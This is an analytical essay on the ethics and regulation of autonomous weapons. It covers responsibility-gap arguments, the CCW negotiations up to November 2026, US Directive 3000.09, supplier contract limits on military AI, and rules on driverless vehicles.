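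Sparrow considers three candidates for blame and rejects them all. The programmers designed the system to learn and make its own choices, so they could not predict this one. The commander sent it to fight but did not order it to kill prisoners. The machine cannot suffer, so no one can meaningfully punish it. Yet Sparrow thinks a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that killing people without meeting that condition treats them like vermin, so armies should not use weapons that routinely create this responsibility gap.

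Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reply with the example of child soldiers. A child may be too young to be fully responsible for a killing, but nobody doubts that the adults who armed and led the child are. Likewise, officers and politicians who deploy a robot not competent to choose its targets are responsible for what it does. Other critics look for the responsible person in the military hierarchy. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, thinks the chain of command can solve the problem. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance.

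The blank cheque is the weakest of these replies. Sparrow wants someone who is *justly* responsible, and a general's signature does not make it fair to imprison her for a massacre she could not have foreseen. Simpson and Müller do better because they blame the general for her own act of releasing a weapon she knew might fail.

Simpson and Müller think a robot could kill someone wrongly without anyone being at fault, provided that regulators had set a fair standard of reliability and its makers had met it. Similarly, if engineers build a bridge to a reasonable standard and it collapses in a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years, the deaths may be nobody's fault. Blameless deaths are easier to accept from a bridge, because most of the people at risk have some reason to want it. A civilian in a war zone gains nothing from the enemy's robots unless they are safer than the enemy's soldiers.

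Sparrow's argument is also stronger against weapons that learn their own standards of conduct than against weapons that follow fixed rules. He says that ordinary fire-and-forget missiles raise no new ethical problem, and his imaginary aircraft has beliefs and values that it can revise. Arkin's governor, by contrast, applies fixed rules that identifiable people wrote, and it records which rule blocked a strike.

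Sparrow considered requiring human approval and thought it would only postpone the problem. Armies want autonomous weapons partly for their speed. As battles speed up, having a person approve every shot becomes a disadvantage, so armies have the same military reasons to remove the person as they had to build the weapon.

### Whether a machine may decide to kill

Asaro's main objection to autonomous weapons is that a killing in war is legitimate only if a person has made an informed decision about that particular use of force. The objection applies however well the machine performs. He compares this to a trial, where a defendant has a right to have people consider the case. A program that made fewer mistakes than judges would still not satisfy that right.

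He also thinks the laws of war cannot work as a rule for sorting people into targets and non-targets. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, and guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) sets three tests. The act must be likely to cause sufficient harm, must cause it directly, and must have the purpose of helping one side against the other. Someone who shoots at soldiers purely to defend himself against an unlawful attack does not meet the last test. An attacker applying that test has to interpret what another person is trying to do. Asaro adds that human approval has little value unless the person has enough time, training and information, and that somebody who presses a button for each name on a list may be no better than an automaton.

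The law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, who oppose a ban, think this objection comes down to a moral principle that people either accept or don't. Asaro replies that the principle is already implicit in the laws of war, which assume that the agents are humans who deliberate. His account of how people wrote those laws is reasonable, but it leaves open whether to keep the assumption if machines turn out to kill fewer civilians.

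Suppose human decision-makers wrongly killed ten civilians in every hundred strikes, and a machine killed five. Asaro's principle seems to accept five extra deaths for the sake of human judgment. He proposes using the machine as an adviser, which could warn an officer of civilians near the target but leave the decision to the officer. This arrangement keeps much of the benefit without creating an AMA, and Arkin himself has suggested advisory systems as another option. It fails when there is no time to consult anyone or when the enemy has jammed the radio link.

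Wallach (2013), in *Terminating the Terminator*, goes further and argues that letting machines pick targets and start using force against them is *mala in se*, evil in itself, like rape and biological weapons. He argues that machines lack discrimination, empathy and the ability to judge proportionality, and cannot be held responsible. Wallach helped found machine ethics and wrote *Moral Machines* with Allen. He has thought at length about how to build AMAs, but still wants a legal limit that would keep them from deciding to kill. He calls the claim that future robots will be more moral than soldiers speculation, and says war is the wrong place to test it.

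Wallach's reasons support a weaker conclusion than "evil in itself". If the objection is that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers, it would no longer apply once they could. He more or less concedes this when he says that the debate would reopen if robots could bear responsibility, perhaps as persons. His argument works better as a case for banning autonomous weapons now and putting the burden of proof on anyone who wants to lift the ban.

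Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban, also worries that a robot has no compassion to stop it from killing civilians. Arkin and colleagues answer that the laws of war already contain much of what compassion would require, including protection for civilians and the wounded, so a robot that obeyed them would act compassionately. Their answer covers unlawful killings but not cases where a soldier could lawfully shoot and decides not to, unless someone has also programmed the robot to show that restraint.

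### Cheap weapons and mass killing

The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks both sides have paid too much attention to accuracy. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2022), he argues that the biggest danger is scale. A quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish could carry three grams of explosive, enough to kill a person at close range, and a shipping container might hold a million of them. Autonomous drones need no pilots or supervision, so a small group could launch them all at once. Russell expects them to become cheap weapons of mass destruction, which an attacker could program to kill all the men of fighting age in a city or everyone in an ethnic group.

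Ethical programming would not prevent a selective massacre, because the attacker would leave it out, and high accuracy would make such a massacre easier. The claim that autonomous weapons will spare civilians depends on armies using them about as often as they now use drones, and against similar targets. If the weapons make attacks cheap and safe for the attacker, there may be many more attacks, and total civilian deaths could rise even if each strike killed fewer people.

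Umbrello, Torres and De Bellis (2019), in *The Future of War*, accept that low cost could encourage states to stockpile autonomous weapons and use them more readily. They answer that ethical weapons would not extend a war beyond its original scope, and that the threat of retaliation by swarms might deter attacks without the risk of nuclear winter. The first answer holds only if the other side's weapons are ethical too. Deterrence also works poorly when nobody can identify the attacker, and a cheap swarm might leave few clues about who sent it.

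Russell hoped to persuade governments by appealing to their self-interest. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969 because he had become convinced that they would ultimately make the United States less secure. The argument was that once scientists had perfected these weapons, they would become cheap and widespread, which would disadvantage a country that already had powerful, expensive weapons. Russell thinks small autonomous weapons threaten the major powers in the same way. His argument applies most clearly to small weapons aimed at people, and less clearly to an autonomous submarine that hunts other submarines.

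### Regulation instead of a ban

Anderson and Waxman argue that armies will adopt autonomy in small steps, so there will be no obvious moment to ban it. They also think a ban could be unethical if it kept more precise weapons off the battlefield. They want the United States to develop norms for using the weapons under the existing laws of war instead. Asaro objects that they assume the technology is inevitable. He adds that gradual change is a reason to draw a line early, since steps that each look harmless may lead to an outcome nobody would have chosen. He notes that the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions did not eliminate those weapons, but made them less profitable to manufacture and more costly to use.

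Arkin's position is closer to a ban than his reputation suggests. Arkin (2015) supported a moratorium on developing and deploying autonomous weapons until researchers knew whether the weapons could save civilians, and said he would not oppose a ban if they could not. Even if they could, he would confine them to narrow missions such as clearing rooms or countering snipers, in wars between states where civilians are less likely to be present, and alongside human soldiers who could override them. In the same period, Wallach wanted a five-year moratorium on deployment. They disagree mainly about what should happen if the research succeeds.

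Umbrello and his co-authors would write a similar test into law. States would prohibit any autonomous weapon unless it was programmed with agreed moral rules, meaning the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and could judge targets at least as well as a human. They wrote that existing weapons could not reliably tell combatants from civilians, so in 2019 their selective moratorium would have worked much like a total ban, though it would loosen as the technology improved.

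They also make the bolder claim that once such weapons exist, humans should no longer fight. They argue that ethical action requires acting for reasons, which humans rarely do and a suitably built machine always does. If that were true, courts could hardly try anyone for war crimes, and there would be little reason to trust the people who wrote the machine's rules. The proposal for selective moratoria would be stronger without this claim.

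The philosopher Don Howard defends Arkin's approach in Dakota Digital Review's *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, but concedes that nobody can write a rule for every situation in battle. He and a colleague want to supplement fixed rules with neural networks that acquire moral habits through training, somewhat as children do. Arkin objects that nobody could then predict the weapon's choices or get a proper justification for them. Howard replies that people are unpredictable too, and mostly invent their justifications afterwards. But a court can try an unpredictable soldier, so his reply brings back Sparrow's problem, because the learning that would help a weapon handle unforeseen cases also makes it harder to say who is responsible for its mistakes.

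Howard's best example is the American attack on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015. He argues that a drone with Arkin's governor would not have fired on its own, because its rules would have included the hospital's coordinates and protected any building marked with a red cross or red crescent. This assumes that someone had loaded the coordinates or that the sensors could detect a marking. But the same safeguard could be installed in an aircraft with a human crew, where it would block or flag an order to fire on a protected site. The example therefore supports using the governor, but it is a weak argument for removing the human.

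Howard would build regulation on Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to check whether a new weapon would break international law. By his count, 174 states have ratified the protocol. The United States has not, but its armed forces review new weapons anyway. He wants experts to set detailed standards for each type of weapon. Britain's Brimstone missile, which can choose a target within a set area, would only have to tell tanks from passenger cars, while a robot guarding a checkpoint would need much finer judgment about people.

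He admits that some reviews are perfunctory, that few states certify that they carry them out regularly, and that a state can avoid one by calling a new weapon a minor modification. Avoiding review this way is especially easy with software, since an update can change how a weapon picks targets without changing anything an outsider can see.

### Checking that states comply

Compliance with either a ban or regulation is hard to verify because a drone's autonomy can lie entirely in its software. A state could show inspectors a drone that waits for human approval, then remove that requirement in wartime.

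A rule that allowed only ethical weapons would be at least as hard to enforce as a ban, though opponents of a ban often treat the difficulty of enforcing it as decisive. Russell has replied to them that checking whether an enemy's autonomous weapons are ethical is no easier than checking whether the enemy has obeyed a ban. *Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014) maintains that outsiders can establish whether such a weapon complies with humanitarian law only by capturing, dismantling and testing it. The results would apply only to that weapon and the version of the software it was running.

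Howard expects states to refuse to reveal their designs, so he proposes that they demonstrate their weapons' performance in realistic tests. A test can show that a weapon is able to spare a hospital, but not that the army will keep the same software running in battle. A ban may sometimes be easier to check. If a drone keeps hitting moving targets while its radio link is jammed, it is probably steering itself, although an operator may have chosen the target before losing contact. There is no comparable outward sign that a weapon's ethical constraints are switched on.

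States have sometimes banned weapons without solving this problem. Umbrello and his co-authors suggest adding a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose existing protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which prohibits laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, is a precedent for banning a weapon early and without being able to inspect every device. States agreed to it before such weapons were widely used, and it includes no system of inspections. The ban depends on a weapon's purpose, so armies may still use lasers to measure distances or guide bombs, even though these can injure eyes.

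The comparison with blinding lasers is weaker in two respects. A pattern of eye injuries would suggest that a banned laser had been used, whereas the wounds from a drone strike are the same whether a person or a program chose the target. States also gave up little by renouncing blinding lasers, because they had many other ways to disable an enemy. Autonomous weapons could offer speed, numbers and resistance to jamming, so a state that suspected its rival of cheating would have more reason to cheat too.

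A limit on size would be easier to check. In 2019, Russell joined supporters and opponents of a ban at a meeting that considered prohibiting autonomous weapons below a minimum weight and explosive payload. The model was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles under 400 grams. An inspector can weigh a captured drone without reading its code, and the rule would address the swarms that worry Russell most. He considers it better than nothing but far from ideal, because it would concede that machines may decide whom to kill. Autonomous tanks, submarines and fighter aircraft would remain legal, and keeping AMAs out of them would require a separate rule that inspectors could not enforce by weighing the weapons.

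## International and national rules on autonomous weapons

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. A state may therefore build a weapon that finds and attacks tanks, ships or people without human approval, as long as it can use that weapon within the general law of war. States have discussed special rules in Geneva since 2014. In November 2026 they agreed to continue the talks for two more years, without deciding whether any resulting rules will be legally binding. In the meantime, national policies and suppliers' contracts provide some rules.

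### What the law already requires

International humanitarian law puts three main duties on the people who plan and carry out attacks. They must distinguish civilians from combatants, refrain from attacking if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the military gain, and take feasible precautions to protect civilians. These duties also apply to attacks with autonomous weapons, but Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that the person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what, when or where it will strike.

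A *loitering munition* is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives on it. An officer who releases one has to consider everything it might treat as a target while it is in the air, whereas an officer who fires a shell at a bridge can check that bridge first.

Even so, the law does not require a person to approve each strike. At the last session of the Geneva expert group, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, the delegate of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) agreed with several states that humanitarian law does not necessarily demand direct human control over the weapon itself, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate. People must control the weapon's effects in the particular attack, which means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them. The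 ICRC wants a treaty, so it had no reason to understate the existing law. On this reading, an army could lawfully use an artificial moral agent (AMA) as a weapon if its commanders could keep the effects within legal limits.

The main check before a weapon reaches the battlefield is the legal review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which Don Howard wanted to make the basis of regulation. A state must review any weapon it develops, buys or adopts, and must consider whether using it would be unlawful in some circumstances, even if not in all. The state's own lawyers carry out the review and need not publish their conclusions. For an autonomous weapon, they need evidence of how it performs where the military intends to use it, since software that reliably identifies warships on the open sea may fail to do so in a harbour crowded with ferries.

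Article 36 binds only states that have joined the protocol, and Türkiye has not. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September 2026, Türkiye said it would carry out legal reviews only as its own obligations require, and it did not accept that the expert group's wording reflected rules binding on every state.

States have also not settled when a modified weapon needs a new review, so the loophole that Howard admitted for "minor modifications" remains. France and the United States both said in September that this question still needs work.

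### The two-tier approach

Most proposals for new rules follow a *two-tier approach*, under which states would prohibit some autonomous weapons outright and regulate the rest. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the ICRC's proposal would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target humans. The first ban would cover weapons whose effects their users cannot adequately foresee, which would likely include weapons that keep learning after launch. The second would cover a drone that hunts for individual fighters, however accurate it is.

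All other autonomous weapons would fall into the second tier, which would limit how armies use them. The strictest limit is on targets. In an August 2026 working paper, the ICRC (2026) recommended restricting autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and radar stations. A taxi carrying enemy soldiers or a school sheltering them can also be a lawful target, but only because of its current use, and it becomes a civilian object again when the soldiers leave. A tank is much less likely to change status between the launch and the strike, so the weapon has less to assess.

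The ICRC also wants limits on the area a weapon covers, how long it operates and how many attacks it makes. A hypothetical calculation shows why area and time matter. Suppose that one civilian vehicle that the weapon could mistake for a target appears per day in every 10 square kilometres. A weapon that searches 5 square kilometres for an hour would encounter about 0.02 such vehicles on average, while one that searches 500 square kilometres for a day would encounter 50. With the same software, the second mission creates 2,400 times as many chances of a wrongful attack.

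Since 2021, the ICRC has called for human supervision of autonomous weapons that lets people intervene and switch them off in time. This requirement puts a person on the loop, so it is weaker than Wallach's demand that someone authorise every attack.

The ICRC proposes no figures for the limits on area or time. Its delegate told the expert group that the measures then under discussion set no maximum for either, and described them as reflecting how armies already use weapons. Leaving out figures makes the limits easier to apply to very different weapons, from naval mines to drones, but it leaves each commander to decide how large an area is too large.

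The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting humans would stop machines from picking out people as targets, but not from starting attacks in which people die. It would allow a weapon to attack a tank, probably killing the crew, if the other conditions were met. The proposed limits are also useful for avoiding AMAs, because a weapon confined to attacking radar stations in an empty desert for an hour will face few moral choices that its designers did not foresee.

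### From the first meetings to the text of September 2026

States hold these talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the talks to a 2013 mandate, which led to informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016. A formal Group of Governmental Experts took over in 2017. In 2019 it adopted eleven guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for their use. The parties could not agree on stronger action at their 2021 review conference.

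In 2023 they gave the group three years to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding what kind of instrument it would be. The Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* notes that this was the group's first three-year mandate, and that states had asked it to finish by the end of 2025 if possible. The group needed all three years and met formally for a total of 30 days. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, introduced a draft at the second session of 2024. Delegations revised it in later sessions and adopted the final version by consensus on 4 September 2026.

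The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting held the following week, contains the chair's own account of the agreed elements. They are:

1. a description of what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon;
2. a statement that humanitarian law applies, with related prohibitions and regulations;
3. a requirement of control and human judgment, to ensure that users comply with the law;
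4. measures to reduce risk at each stage of a weapon's life, so that people can understand how it will be used and what effects to expect;
5. measures on responsibility and accountability.

France's delegate said the report confirmed the two-tier approach. But the elements are not binding, and the experts only recommended that the review conference endorse them.

The group took years to produce the description. The chair explained on 4 September that it depends on what a weapon is *capable of*, regardless of its designers' intent or its main function. This partly addresses Wallach's worry that engineers can easily make a weapon autonomous. A weapon that already has a switch for autonomous attack meets the description even when the switch is off. The missing rule on modified weapons matters because somebody has to notice if engineers add the code later.

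The chair also explained that the description does not cover a weapon sent against a particular enemy formation that officers have picked out themselves, because they have chosen a specific group of targets. If they instead set the weapon to attack any tank it finds in a valley, the description applies, because they have chosen only a category of target and the weapon selects which tanks to hit.

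The group reached consensus partly by removing text. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), the previous winter's draft, provided that states should not make, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that they could not use lawfully, except in small numbers for training and for developing countermeasures. On 3 September the chair announced that he had deleted a paragraph which, according to Austria, dealt with manufacturing. He explained in another United Nations transcript that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened states' existing duties. Without that paragraph, the elements deal mainly with how armies use the weapons and much less with whether states may own them.

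Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. RBC-Ukraine reported that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the text and removed a requirement that a human check targets preselected by AI before a strike. That requirement would have come closest to putting a human in the loop.

### The votes in New York and the conference in Geneva

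The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote, so a few states cannot block it. In 2025 its resolution 80/57 called on the CCW's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups, counted 156 states in favour. In October 2026, 163 states backed a new resolution in the assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. The ICRC described it as a call to negotiate an instrument. The CCW has only 128 parties, so at least 35 of those 163 states are outside it. The assembly can show how isolated the opponents are, but its resolutions do not bind them.

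Support was also growing inside the CCW. By September 2025, 42 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) put the number at over 70, including 66 parties to the convention.

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the parties start negotiating a treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). They wanted to finish the negotiations within a year. Campaigners had asked for the same timetable, and Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) argued that some states had for years used the consensus rule to block progress.

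Russia led the opposition. HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, written on the last scheduled day, reports that Russia objected on the Monday to the presence of observers, including the European Union and civil society groups. This objection pushed the discussions into an informal format. On the Thursday, Russia repeatedly demanded changes to the draft report, including to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons. RBC-Ukraine's *Россия не сняла возражений* reports that diplomats told The Guardian the Russians were stalling deliberately. The diplomats said the American delegation did look for a compromise, although the United States had proposed a five-year timetable and would not commit to a binding treaty.

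Some opponents of binding rules thought existing humanitarian law was enough. The United States also feared that fixed standards would put its forces at a disadvantage against enemies who ignored them. More than 100 states replied that autonomous weapons raise new problems and require new law.

Both camps included military powers. The Guardian's report, which Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”* also relays, listed China among the states that supported or were open to a new protocol, and South Korea, Japan, Türkiye, Britain, France and Germany among those that preferred a non-binding agreement. The description of France is doubtful, because in September France said it could accept a mandate to negotiate, and at the conference it sought support for a mixture of binding and non-binding rules.

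Early on Saturday 21 November, the parties agreed on a weaker mandate. The expert group will work by consensus through 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement it, along with other possible measures. In 2028 it will recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol to the convention.

The consensus rule shaped nearly every part of this agreement. Some delegations refused to accept the word "negotiate", as the conference's president, Julien Thoni, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, so the parties chose a milder verb. They could not agree on legal form, so they postponed the decision. The talks will focus on how to apply existing law, which suits the states that see no need for more. The group must again agree by consensus,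 so the states that blocked a binding treaty in 2026 can do so again in 2028.

The mandate is still stronger than the last one, which only required the group to formulate elements. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement", though the Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026 and the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Thoni expects the discussions to establish which weapons states can prohibit under humanitarian law and which they can only regulate, so the two-tier approach remains.

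The CCW's history gives little reason to expect a binding protocol soon. The convention has not banned or restricted another type of weapon since the 1990s, although its parties agreed in 2003 on rules for clearing unexploded munitions. States that wanted to ban landmines and cluster munitions eventually negotiated their own treaties outside it. States that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could do the same, or start negotiations through the General Assembly. Either route would probably produce a stricter treaty, but Russia and the United States could stay out of it. South Africa, which supports negotiations, and India, which prefers to continue deliberating, both warned in September against splitting the work between several forums.

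### Control or judgment

Much of the argument in Geneva concerned a few words about the human's role. Four formulas have competed:

| Formula | Who uses it | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Campaigners and many states | Informed and effective human involvement, though supporters disagree about how much |
| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | The expert group's drafts until 2026 | Judgment and control suited to the situation |
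| Control and human judgment | The text of September 2026 | Human judgment about compliance with the law, with control that people may exercise directly or indirectly |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | The United States | As much human judgment as the weapon and the mission call for |

The second and third formulas contain almost the same words, but the order affected what governments would accept. Israel objected that people could easily read the single phrase "human judgment and control" as meaning continuous human control over a weapon in operation. It thought people could exercise judgment when designing the weapon, planning the mission or activating the weapon. Britain also preferred the new order, because human mechanisms are only one part of how armies control their forces and equipment.

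Ireland suggested that people should keep the ability to act on their judgment throughout a weapon's operation. Singapore gave the best practical argument against this, which was that an air defence system may have only seconds to stop an incoming attack, too little time for a person to intervene usefully. Bangladesh had the opposite worry, that the phrase "directly or indirectly" could let human involvement become remote or procedural.

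Both concerns are reasonable, but Singapore's example doesn't justify wording this broad. A system that shoots down missiles needs to react in seconds, but when a munition circles over a town for three hours looking for artillery, there may be time to ask an officer before it attacks. A rule could require approval whenever time and communications allow it, with an exception for defence against incoming weapons.

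The United States has consistently opposed any fixed threshold for human input. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) sets out the US reasoning that the right amount varies with the weapon, the setting and the function, so a system defending against drones may need less than a munition used in a crowded city. On this view, humanitarian law already requires human judgment about distinction, proportionality and precautions, and commanders remain accountable whatever the machine does. In March 2026, American delegates rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care".

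In practice, the American standard and the stricter versions of meaningful human control differ mainly in when the human must decide. For the munition over the town, a commander could meet the American standard by judging before launch that the mission was lawful. A strict reading of meaningful human control would require someone to be able to step in when the munition found a target. If the judgment at launch is enough, the weapon acts alone at the moment of attack, and any moral judgment needed then has to come from its software.

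The American standard is also hard to violate. An army can always say that the level of judgment was appropriate, and outsiders have no clear test for checking that claim. Meaningful human control has a similar weakness, since governments have defined it so differently. The ICRC's limits on targets, area and time may be more useful than either standard because they give a military lawyer something specific to examine. Whether operators exercise real control even when the rules give it to them is a separate, empirical question.

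### US Directive 3000.09

The United States does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does one or the other. Its policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, sets conditions for developing and using these weapons. The department issued the directive in 2012 and updated it in 2023.

The basic condition is that a weapon's design lets commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. Developers must verify the hardware and software and test the weapon under realistic conditions. Lawyers must review it for compliance with the law of war. Senior officials must also approve most new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development begins and again before the armed forces receive them.

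Supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against incoming attacks, like the Phalanx gun, do not need this senior approval, and neither do semi-autonomous weapons that only engage targets an operator has selected. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review, though not the legal one, for urgent military need. An army is most likely to want an untested autonomous weapon during a war, when it can also most easily claim urgency.

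The directive is an internal policy, so the department can change it without asking Congress. In May 2026 it was still the basis of the American position, but other parts of US policy were moving towards more autonomy. In April the Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, is based on Bloomberg's view of the document. The doctrine describes a shift from systems in which humans initiate actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", a move from humans in the loop to humans on the loop. It says the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems, but warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas.

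A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That may accurately describe current practice, but the directive does not require it, and the new doctrine describes a different practice for the future.

In June, President Trump ordered the national security agencies to adopt AI faster and required the systems to be reliable and controllable (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*). In July, Tan argued that the Pentagon's definitions needed an update because people could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant (2026, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*). In October, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous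 Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes December guidance on setting it up.

### Russia and China

Russia said at the preparatory meeting in September that international law fully applies to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing argument for additional preventive bans or restrictions. It also claimed that autonomous weapons have large advantages and could reduce the harm of war, much as Arkin hoped. It called human control an important means of complying with the law, but insisted that each state should decide its form.

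Russia accepts the phrase "human control", which the United States rejected in March, but still has no fixed limit on what its forces may do. Governments can evidently support the same wording for very different reasons, so their agreement on a phrase is poor evidence that they will restrain their armies.

China's position is less clear. In September it said it supported continuing to develop rules within the convention and wanted a mandate that everyone could accept. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* argues that China maintains a rhetorical commitment to human control while leaving itself ample room for interpretation. China's openness to a protocol may be sincere, but it has not yet required China to accept any limits, because Russia's opposition was enough to prevent a protocol.

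### Contract terms as a substitute for law

Where the law allows autonomous weapons, a supplier can still forbid customers to use its products in them. This has become important because armies now buy general-purpose AI models from private companies. A model trained to write and analyse documents could also help choose targets, and the company's terms of use may be the only rule that specifically forbids that use.

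A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense in early 2026 showed the limits of this approach. Anthropic wanted contractual restrictions on the use of its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but the department insisted on access for "any lawful use". Neither American nor international law bans autonomous weapons as such, so that wording would have let the department use the models in them, subject to its own directive and the law of war. The department then reached an agreement with OpenAI that, according to the Lieber Institute, referred to existing policy requirements for human control.

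A supplier's own ban stays in place when the government changes its policy, whereas a clause that refers to existing policy is only as strict as that policy, and this policy allows autonomous weapons after review. Such a clause might still constrain the department somewhat if it fixed the rules as they stood at signing, because the department could not then loosen them for that supplier's models by rewriting its directive.

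Even a strict contract has weaknesses that a treaty would not have. It binds one supplier and one customer, and a customer who dislikes the terms can go elsewhere. The supplier may also struggle to tell whether the customer is following the terms, especially when the work is classified. And a supplier cannot impose terms on an army that builds its own models or downloads one with public weights.

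One advantage of contracts over the Geneva talks is that a company can adopt a restriction without the consent of 128 governments. If all the leading suppliers refused the same use, the department would have to build its own model or accept a weaker one. But the suppliers compete for the same contracts, so each has a commercial reason to accept terms that a rival has turned down.

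## Laws that ban driverless vehicles or require a human driver

Campaigners against autonomous weapons want a treaty that requires a human to be in control, and road law began with one. The *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), usually called the Vienna Convention, provides that "every moving vehicle or combination of vehicles shall have a driver". It defines a driver as a person, who must be able to control the vehicle at all times. A country that applied these words literally could not allow an empty robotaxi on its roads.

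The preamble gives the drafters' aims as easier international traffic and safer roads. They were not worried about machines making moral decisions, because in 1968 a vehicle without a driver was out of control. The article that requires a driver also recommends that pack animals and cattle have one.

Governments have since loosened the requirement twice. A 2016 amendment still required a driver, but let the driver hand driving tasks to the vehicle if the technology met United Nations vehicle rules or if the driver could override it or switch it off, according to CLEPA's *Vienna Conventions from 1968 are still at the core of automated driving*, a note from the European car-parts industry.

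Article 34 bis went further. It leaves the sentence about drivers in place but treats the requirement for a driver as satisfied while a vehicle is using an automated driving system (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34 BIS*, 2021). The system must comply with the relevant technical regulations and with the country's own law on how people may operate it.

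The effect is limited to each country's own territory, so this article does not entitle a car that lawfully drives itself in Germany to do so in Austria.

The amendment would pass unless, within a year, at least a third of the convention's parties objected or asked for a conference. United Nations treaty records list it as accepted in January 2022, and it took effect that July. The British Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Proposal of Amendment to Article 1* maintained that the convention had always been flexible enough for automated vehicles and that the new article only made this clear.

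Even on that view, the change means that a government can no longer rely on the treaty to require a human in every car. If it wants that requirement in order to avoid artificial moral agents (AMAs), it has to write the rule itself.

### Germany's technical supervisor and Britain's licensed operator

Germany legalised driverless vehicles a year before Article 34 bis took effect. Its Autonomous Driving Act came into force on 28 July 2021 and allows SAE Level 4 vehicles on public roads within specified operating areas, as the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2021) explains. Nobody has to sit in the vehicle, but the law requires a *technical supervisor* outside it.

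The Vienna Convention was the main reason for the technical supervisor role. According to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *New German draft law on autonomous driving*, the drafters included a responsible person to comply with the international rules then in force. The supervisor did not have to watch the vehicle constantly. The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024) summarises the design as no driver and no remote driving, with technical supervision "in line with" the convention.

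The statute, published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz (the justice ministry), defines the supervisor as a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve driving manoeuvres. For example, if the car can pass a broken-down lorry only by crossing a solid line, it puts itself in a safe state, proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge it. The supervisor then decides whether the car may go ahead.

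This puts a human in the loop for the few decisions in which the car would have to break a traffic rule to continue. It would also cover a passenger in labour who asks a robotaxi to run a red light, since the car would need a person's approval to do so. But the supervisor has no part in decisions the car must make in a fraction of a second. The same act deals with unavoidable crashes by regulating the car's software in advance.

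Article 34 bis weakened the original legal reason for the supervisor, but Germany kept the role. Since 1 December 2025, a separate ordinance has also let people drive vehicles on public roads from a control room, as heise online's *Federal government creates legal basis for the use of remote-controlled cars* reported.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its own equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately if needed. A car whose safety depends on someone being ready to take the wheel therefore does not count as self-driving.

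Under the act, some vehicles will have a *user-in-charge*, a person in a position to drive who may have to take over when the car signals. This person cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself. Other vehicles will have no user-in-charge, so a licensed operator must detect and deal with problems during the journey. In both cases, the company that obtained the vehicle's authorisation is responsible for how it drives.

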